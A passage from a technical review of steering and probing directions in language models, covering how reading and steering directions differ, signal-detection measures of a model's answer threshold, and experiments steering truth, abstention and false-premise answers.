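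σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv).

J is a matrix that converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in the scores of all tokens. The vector r has a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other token, and the subscript p means that each token is weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the push changes the tokens' scores relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, is σ_p(r) = √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%, so a concept that hardly fits the current text is difficult to promote. The third, alignment, measures whether the push raises the scores of the concept's words rather than those of other words. When alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

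They applied this to 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Capacity was concentrated in an effective 23 to 47 directions per model, about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions. This agrees fairly well with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that one could push 1.3–1.5 times as hard along the best probe as along the mean difference for the same side effect.

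To see how the factors combine, the researchers steered on 16,000 passages of web text. Low capacity reduced the effect on the concept by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. In one example, they steered with a mean difference for green on the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but an alignment of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green", seven positions earlier, therefore had a first-order effect 3.2 times as large.

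Shafran and Geva then built probes they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the sensitivity of the later computation over many texts and kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained an ordinary linear probe with its weights restricted to those directions. To test it, they steered the continuations of 16 neutral openings and had a language model rate each one's fluency and how well it expressed the concept.

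Causal probes improved the combined score for concept and fluency over ordinary probes by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently put weight on directions that helped a little with detection but not with steering. However, causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which is far easier to compute.

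Whether high capacity is an advantage depends on the standard. Capacity is defined by the matrix JᵀF_pJ, where F_p depends only on the next-token probabilities. This is the same kind of matrix as F in Luo and colleagues' formula for side effects, so a direction with more capacity changes the output more per unit of length, whether or not the change is intended. When the side effect is held fixed on the same text, this advantage cancels out and only responsiveness and alignment remain. Shafran and Geva tuned the strength of each direction separately and used fluency as the main check on damage, so their gains don't show how causal probes would compare at a fixed side effect.

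### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an exact relation between reading and steering directions, under certain assumptions. The theory applies to the final hidden state h, where the probability of token t is proportional to exp(u_t · h), and to concepts that can change on their own in the next word, such as English to French or male to female.

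The reading direction of a concept comes from pairs of words. If u_queen − u_king points the same way as u_woman − u_man and all similar differences, that shared direction γ represents the change from male to female. When the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are exactly (u_queen − u_king) · h, so γ works as a probe. Park and colleagues argue that γ has an advantage over a fitted probe because it does not depend on correlations between concepts in a dataset. For example, if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a fitted probe for French may partly detect men.

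The steering direction for a concept must change that concept without changing others that can vary independently of it. Suppose the best direction for reading whether a word is French rather than English is (1, 0), and the best one for reading whether it is female rather than male is (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log-odds of French by 1 but also raises the log-odds of a female word by 0.8. Adding (0.6, −0.8) raises the log-odds of French by only 0.6 but leaves the log-odds of a female word unchanged, so (0.6, −0.8) is the right direction for changing the language, even though (1, 0) is the best for reading it.

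The angle between two reading directions has no fixed meaning in this theory. One can multiply every u_t by an invertible matrix A and every h by the inverse of A's transpose, and all the probabilities stay the same even though the angles between the u_t vectors change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose a new way to measure angles, the causal inner product ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, in which concepts that can vary independently are always at right angles. If there are enough such concepts, the same matrix M converts a reading direction into the corresponding steering direction:

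steering direction = Mγ

To estimate M, they assume that independent concepts are also uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, a random French word should be about as likely to refer to a woman as any other random word. This assumption narrows M to a family of matrices, from which they choose the inverse of the covariance of the vectors u_t. They acknowledge that they have no principled reason for this choice.

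Haufe and colleagues also multiply a reading direction by a matrix, but they use the covariance of the hidden states, which describes the data. M comes from the model's output vocabulary. The two conversions agree only if the matrices are closely related.

In experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, Park and colleagues found consistent directions for various concepts, and evidence that the inner product they used reflects how the concepts relate in meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this and related work, reports that right angles between concept directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. If so, finding right angles is weak evidence that the inner product captures the concepts' meaning.

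Sadeghi and Becker's results fit the theory's general claim that reading and steering directions differ in the ordinary coordinates of the hidden state. But the researchers did not estimate M, so their results do not test it. They also steered at intermediate layers, where the later computation isn't a single multiplication, and truthfulness is a property of a whole answer that no set of word pairs expresses. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect Mγ to be the best steering direction in such an experiment.

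The theory also gives each concept one steering direction for all texts, which conflicts with Shafran and Geva's results at intermediate layers. They calculated the best direction for promoting a concept separately in each text. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction taken from another text achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. Some of this variation would remain even at the final layer, because their measure weights tokens by their probability in each text.

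The causal inner product requires independent concepts to have directions at right angles to one another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d such directions. If a model represents more than d independent concepts, no choice of M can separate them all, and steering one concept must disturb some of the others. The causal inner product can still hold for a smaller set of concepts, but steering one of them may affect concepts outside the set.

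## The model's own answer threshold

Steering can correct many of a model's answers without making it better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. If a model answers "True" only when the evidence is overwhelming, steering it slightly toward "True" will fix some of its mistakes, but the same steering would add mistakes in a model that already answers "True" too readily. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to find the point at which the model switches answers, which a probe's boundary does not show.

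### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, describes a two-way decision with two numbers. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the evidence separates the two classes. The criterion, c, measures where the answer threshold lies. Both depend on the hit rate H, which is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false statements that it calls true:

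d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.023) ≈ −2. A positive c means the threshold lies above the midpoint between the classes, so the model answers "True" less often than it would with a threshold at the midpoint.

Suppose a model answers "True" to 50% of true statements and 2.3% of false ones. Then d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½(0 − 2) = 1. The table compares this model with three altered versions, assuming equal numbers of true and false statements.

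| Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| Threshold lowered by 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Threshold lowered by 2 | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 74% |
| Better evidence, same criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3 | 1 | 84% |

Lowering the threshold by 2 flips almost half of the answers but leaves accuracy unchanged. Lowering it by 1 raises accuracy as much as better evidence does, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the threshold or the evidence changed.

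With a fixed linear readout, adding a steering vector changes the evidence by the same amount for every statement. This has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount, so d′ cannot change. Steering with a fixed vector can improve sensitivity only if the later layers respond to the vector differently for different statements.

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence is equally spread out in both classes. Suppose it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for false statements, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for true ones. The formula then gives d′ = 1 with the threshold at 0 and d′ = 2 with the threshold at 2, although the evidence is the same. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions of a study of factual questions, using the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence. This probability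 varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Researchers who can see the answer margins can avoid this problem by computing the AUROC from them and converting it to d′ with the formula d′ = √2 · z(AUROC). This value does not depend on the threshold, and it can be computed even if the model gives the same answer every time.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a nearly pure case of a misplaced threshold. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the premises of an argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

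A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but much of this information was also present in the model's output, where the margin for "YES" over "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. The model still answered "YES" every time, because every margin was positive and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above the switching point. Villuri and colleagues used other argument structures to choose a constant, and subtracting it from every margin raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin to the switching point and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC hardly changed.

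Most of the gap between the probe and the answers therefore came from the threshold, and the researchers could close it without access to the hidden states. However, the correction depends on the prompt's wording and worked less well when they applied it to a different phrasing. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed correction was also only partly effective in speech models that identify emotions. Removing each model's constant bias toward certain options closed 27–87% of the gap caused by how the models turn scores into a choice.

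Subtracting a constant from the answer margin can't fix errors in how the margin ranks conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the answer margin of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options, which means it ranked nearly every pair of conclusions the wrong way round.

### Answers that rank texts the wrong way round

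Laubrock found many rankings that were worse than chance, though less extreme. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, which the developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

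Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies also separated them well, so the information was easy to find. The models' own answers hardly reflected this information. The next table gives the d′ of the answers before and after post-training, calculated from the AUROC of the answer margins, with the same prompt for both versions.

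| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

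Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34. The average decline was similar across three versions of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three.

A shifted threshold cannot explain the negative values. It changes how many texts a model attributes to an AI, but not which texts get higher scores. Even a threshold that gives every text the same answer only reduces performance to chance. A negative d′ means that the model's preference for "AI" tended to be stronger for human texts than for AI texts. If the scores for human and AI texts have unequal spreads, an extreme threshold can push a d′ computed from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate slightly below zero, but Laubrock's values come from the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The negative values also don't mean that most of the models' answers were wrong. In 23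 of the 36 conditions in the table, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

The signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe fitted on the newspaper segments ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a median d′ of about −0.5. A model that used the same signs for every text could therefore do well on newspapers and worse than chance on chats, without reading a shared "AI-written" direction backward.

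Laubrock tested this explanation by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles with correct authorship labels. After this training, the d′ of its answers was 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but −0.58 on the chats. When the labels were random, d′ was −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21. A probe could still read the authorship of the chats almost as well as before the training. The model's answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted before the training. Training can teach a model a readout that works for one kind of text but fails for another. The experiment doesn't establish that the developers' post-training lowered d′ for this reason, since fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline.

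### How post-training repaired negation

For negated statements about cities, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly in all six models, both before and after post-training. The d′ of the models' answers rose from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2, and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value, in Apertus. The two Gemma models also improved, although their base versions assigned little probability to either "True" or "False". The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already classified the statements perfectly.

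The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models also had badly placed thresholds, shifted toward "False" (c = 2.6 and 3.0). Moving the thresholds would not have been enough, because the evidence behind the answers was weak in OLMo 2 and inverted in Apertus. The problem may have been negation. A probe fitted on plain statements had a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus when tested on negated statements, as one would expect if "not" had no effect on its output. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the first stage of post-training, the d′ of a probe fitted in the same way had the correct sign in both models.

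To find where fine-tuning had repaired the answers, Laubrock copied hidden states from each model's fine-tuned version into its base version. At layer 16 of 32, copying only the states at positions after the statement repaired the answers completely. In OLMo 2, copying the states of the statement itself at layer 12 also transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed both how the model represents a negated statement and how it reads that representation out. In Apertus, the statement's own states transferred at most 23%. The explanation that the base model represents the statement correctly but reads it out wrongly therefore fits Apertus better than OLMo 2.

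### Moving the criterion

A sentence in the prompt can move a model's criterion, c. Laubrock told the models that an AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers were not almost all the same, c moved reliably every time, but sensitivity, d′, only three times. The two measures can therefore be separated in practice, though not perfectly.

Dong, Hu and colleagues showed in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that steering can do the same for decisions to act. On a benchmark where models decide whether to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, so the two models needed corrections in opposite directions.

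Criteria from different benchmarks are hard to compare, since c depends on the mix of examples. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote 1,880 questions for which a rule computes the evidence. Each asks whether it would be wise to use a certain tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. The evidence score is

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|,

where v is how far the room is from normal and m is how far the tool moves it. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores 2 in a room that is two steps too dry, and −2 in one that is three steps too wet. The right answer is "Yes" whenever ΔU is positive. To each model's answers, the researchers fitted the curve

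P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)),

where σ is the logistic function, the slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the criterion, the score at which the model says "Yes" half the time.

Of the 21 models for which the researchers could determine τ well, 18 were too reluctant to act. But when they asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", the apparent reluctance of 4 of 16 models proved to be mostly a preference for saying "No".

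They then steered five models along a direction fitted to each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers. On the tool-calling benchmark, c moved toward acting in all five. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool 55% of the time instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. In three of the five models, the shift was at least three times as large as with random directions. The value of d′ stayed about the same, but this is less informative because the researchers had only considered steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

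A training experiment gives better evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves and, separately, to answer correctly. Each cell in the table gives a, τ and accuracy on new questions.

| Model | Before training | Imitating the steered copy | Learning the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 2.33 / 60% | 0.55 / −2.11 / 64% | 1.09 / −0.02 / 78% |
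| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 1.88 / 65% | 0.73 / 0.86 / 70% | 1.22 / 0.18 / 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 / 2.17 / 59% | 0.35 / 0.30 / 61% | 1.56 / −0.41 / 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 / 3.47 / 59% | 0.42 / 0.19 / 62% | 1.16 / 0.08 / 79% |

Imitating the steered copy moved τ toward acting but did not significantly change a. Accuracy rose a little because all four models had been too reluctant to act. Learning the correct answers changed both τ and a, and raised accuracy far more. On other benchmarks, the imitating models were also readier to act, but the AUROC of their answers hardly changed. Accuracy there mostly fell if a model had already been too ready to act.

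Moving a criterion can change behavior substantially. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is good evidence that the steering direction affects the model's willingness to answer. Testing whether the model also became better at choosing which questions to decline would require measuring how often it declined questions it would have answered correctly and, separately, those it would have got wrong.

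### Answers close to the threshold

How many answers flip also depends on how close they were to the threshold. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models steering as adding the same amount to the log-odds of a behavior, whatever the input. The log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the behavior. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.2% to only 1.5%. The paper's full model, which also accounts for examples in the prompt, predicted Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data.

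Suppose a model gives four shaky answers and four firm ones, with the following log-odds of saying "I don't know" instead.

| Answers | Log-odds before steering | Flips after adding 2 | Flips after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky | −0.5, −1, −1.5, −3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Firm | −1.5, −4.5, −5, −6 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The weaker push flips three times as many answers when applied to uncertain answers as the stronger push does when applied to confident ones. A researcher who tested one direction on uncertain answers and another on confident ones could easily mistake the weaker direction for the stronger one.

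Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern in real answers. They asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and let them say "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones. If none of the six was correct, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated the first answer, and confident when at least four did. They then steered the models toward "unknown", using the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table gives the percentage-point increase in abstentions.

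| Answers before steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The random direction, which had the same side effect on neutral text as the "unknown" direction, also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones. Part of the contrast therefore arises because uncertain answers are easier to change with any intervention. The "unknown" direction still had a much larger effect than the random one.

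This doesn't show that the models detected that their uncertain answers were wrong. The direction came mostly from questions on which the models had already abstained, and a general push toward "I don't know" would change the least stable answers first. But the labels only approximate the distance to the threshold, because an answer that rarely recurs may alternate with other wrong answers rather than with "I don't know".

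Sadeghi and Becker also looked at wrong answers for which at least one sample had been correct. Steering toward "unknown" corrected 11% of them in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. They attribute these corrections to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied, rather than to the models retrieving the facts. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so the percentages are imprecise.

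Steering models toward abstention only on questions that a probe had flagged raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma. Steering every question, at a strength that lost as many correct answers, raised them by 25, 12 and 15 points. The probe therefore improved the choice of questions on which to abstain, at least in Qwen, where the difference was large.

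### What to report besides the flip rate

A flip rate depends on both the strength of a direction and how close the answers already were to the threshold. The change in the answer margin separates the two better. In the example with shaky and firm answers, the weaker push changes the log-odds by 2 in both groups, although the flip rates are 75% and 25%. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the slope of the average answer margin against the steering dose. An average can hide answers that move the wrong way, as about a third did in Braun and colleagues' experiments, so the spread of the individual changes matters too.

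Flip rates remain useful if researchers group answers by their margin before steering and, within each group, report the rates for the chosen direction and for random directions at the same level of side effects. Free text often has no single answer margin. Researchers can instead sample repeatedly or measure the entropy of the first answer token, which takes less compute. In the PopQA experiment, this entropy distinguished uncertain from confident errors better than the probe did.

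If the correct answers are known, a study should also report the hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC of the answer margins before and after steering. If both rates rise while the AUROC stays the same, steering has moved the criterion. A study can also add a constant to the model's score for one answer, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and compare the effect with steering. Dong and colleagues used 50 labeled examples to choose the constant and, separately, the steering dose. The constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

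## Truth directions and their effect on factual answers

Researchers have steered models along many truth directions, with conflicting results for the simplest one, the mean difference between true and false statements. It had the strongest effect in some experiments and the weakest in another. In a separate experiment, steering along the mean difference between invented and real names made a model fabricate more answers, although this direction separated the two kinds of name perfectly.

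### Making a model accept a false statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued early for the mean difference. They wrote simple statements about city locations, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested models from the Llama 2 family. They included negated statements because a probe that seems to detect truth may only be detecting probable text. The correlation between truth and the log-probability that the 70B model gave the text was 0.95 for the plain Spanish statements and −0.89 for the negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

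To decide where to steer, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B model two solved examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in hidden states from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. This made "TRUE" more likely mainly when they copied states at the name of the city, the end of the statement, or the last position of the prompt. They chose to steer at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but is still several tokens away from giving its answer.

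They compared logistic probes with "mass-mean" probes, which use the mean difference. To set the dose, they scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave that probe the same score as the average true statement. They then measured

normalized effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where each D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". D_false and D_true come from unsteered false and true statements. The effect is 0 if steering changes nothing, and 1 if the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. To steer true statements toward "FALSE", they subtracted the direction and swapped the two baselines.

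The table shows the effects of steering on statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Each cell lists the effect of steering from false to true first and from true to false second.

| Texts used to fit the direction | 13B, logistic | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
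| City locations, plain and negated | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The probes fitted on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the mean difference steered far better. In the 70B model the gap was small, and the logistic probe steered better in two of the eight comparisons based on true and false statements. Classification accuracy was again a poor predictor of how strongly a direction steered the model. In the 70B model, the mean difference from plain and negated city statements classified poorly but had the largest effect of any direction on false statements.

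Marks and Tegmark fitted the direction in the last row of the table on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. This direction is the mean difference between likely and unlikely text, and as a truth probe it did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet in the 13B model it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, close to the 0.77 for the direction fitted on city locations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because true Spanish statements are much more probable than false ones. If so, the other directions' effect on these statements could also come partly from probability rather than truth.

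A language model may represent truth because information about whether the text so far has been true helps it predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They trained a one-layer network on data with this property. It memorized individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions. On this account, a truth direction describes text that the model has already processed, which may matter for where one steers.

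### Raising the probability of the right answer

Accepting a claim is different from producing a fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the second by cutting statements off before the answer. They steered the last token of "The city of Riga is located in", once in each direction, and measured how the log-probability of "Latvia" changed. They did the same for random tokens of equal length and calculated

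effect = (change in "Latvia" when pushed up − change when pushed down) − (the same difference for the random tokens).

Suppose pushing up raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.3 and pushing down lowers it by 0.2, while the random tokens change by 0.1 and −0.1. The difference between pushing up and pushing down is 0.5 for "Latvia" and 0.2 for the random tokens, so the effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Subtracting the random tokens' difference removes any shift that affects all tokens equally. The researchers divided each effect by the residual variation and took the absolute value.

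The comparison covered four directions in 48 pairings of model and subject area (16 models and three subject areas). One of the four comes from TTPD, a method that fits one direction for truth and another for whether a statement contains "not". The interventions used strengths of one and three standard deviations of each probe's scores.

| Direction | Effect, dose 1 | Effect, dose 3 | Significant pairings, dose 1 | Significant pairings, dose 3 |
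|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 0.155 | 7 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| SVM | 0.253 | 0.334 | 28 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 32 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The mean difference steered least well at both doses. TTPD steered almost as well as sAwMIL, even though it classified statements from new subject areas much less reliably.

Because the effects have no sign, a significant result can come from a direction that lowers the probability of "Latvia" when it should raise it. The comparison with random tokens also doesn't distinguish raising the probability of the correct country from raising the probability of country names in general. Comparing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "Estonia", would be a stricter control.

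In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. For each of 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they paired the correct answer with the answer to another question of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. They then measured how steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

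They mainly wanted to know how general a truth direction is. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one kind also worked well on the other four. These probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying (AUROCs of about 0.55), but a probe fitted on all the data worked on everything.

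To predict when a probe would carry over, they needed a better measure than the ordinary cosine between two probes. They used

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In the earlier example of two numbers that each equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. With equal numbers of true and false statements, all four entries of Σ are 1, so the new measure is also 1, which correctly predicts that the probes agree on every statement. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

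The steering experiment used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues first ran INLP, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction, on all the domains together to find general directions. They then ran it on individual domains, using what was left of the representations after removing the general directions. The directions from this second step classified their own domain well but were near chance on the others.

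When Ying and colleagues steered at layer 15, the domain-specific directions improved the score by an average of 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only 1.05 and 0.93. Effects this small need to be compared with those of random directions, but the main comparison doesn't include any. The improvement came mostly from questions where the model already favored the correct answer. The domain-specific directions added about 0.10 for the most confident tenth of questions, but steering had hardly any effect for the least confident tenth, where the model favored the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering adjusts confidence and does not reliably flip answers.

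They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and so useful for detection but not for steering. They also mention a simpler explanation that fits their results. The general direction came partly from examples in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user, and the direction specific to those examples lowered the score even more than the general one did. That part of the blend would therefore lower the score on plain factual questions.

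### Detecting an error without correcting it

Many factual errors start with a question that has a false premise. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and similar questions about real things. A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onward, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

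Steering along the mean difference between the two kinds of question had the wrong effect, making the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues report the direction of this change but not its size. They think the mean difference reflects how the prompts were built, because the tokens it promotes have no clear common meaning.

They had more success with a direction built by hand from the unembedding matrix. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Paris". Adding this direction at layers 20–25 lowered the fabrication rate from about 70% to 40%, without making the model refuse any of the 50 real questions.

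Steering near the output along a direction made from "Unfortunately" directly raises the scores of cautious words, much like adding a constant to one answer's score. The model can still answer real questions under this steering simply because its answers to them are further from its threshold for refusing. The result therefore doesn't show that the model began to use information that the names were invented.

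The researchers then rotated the hand-built direction by 15 degrees toward a second one, made from words that open a refusal. Compared with no steering, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. Without a comparison to the unrotated direction on these questions, it is unclear how much the rotation contributed. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

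Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested how Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text, responds to false premises. When a prompt stated a falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for one to four of 25 facts, depending on the wording. When the question presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18.

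They selected 25 wrong answers for which the correct word still ranked among the top ten candidates in layers 19–29. Most were answers to questions of this second kind. To read the candidates, they used a method that estimates how a hidden state would affect the model's vocabulary scores. They then removed various directions from those layers and reran the model on the same questions.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed |
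|---|---|---|
| The false word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| The correct word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| An unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Premise-truth probe | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

Removing the false word's direction also made three answers worse. The controls show that general disturbance to the model did not cause the corrections. But the intervention acts on a particular word rather than on truth. When Davide and Collovà removed the correct word's direction from 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the word disappeared from 99 of the answers.

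The last row of the table covers a logistic probe that Davide and Collovà fitted on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but failed to correct any answer. They conclude that a concept can be readable without controlling what the model writes.

That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers removed the probe's direction only from layers 19–29, where its accuracy was about 61%, so the model could already have used the information at layer 10. They also tested an unlikely prediction, that removing the direction would repair answers in which the model had accepted a false premise. If the model uses the direction to notice false premises, removing it should make the model accept more of them. A better test would remove the direction on prompts where the model had corrected the falsehood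 and check whether it still did.

### The same push after different conversations

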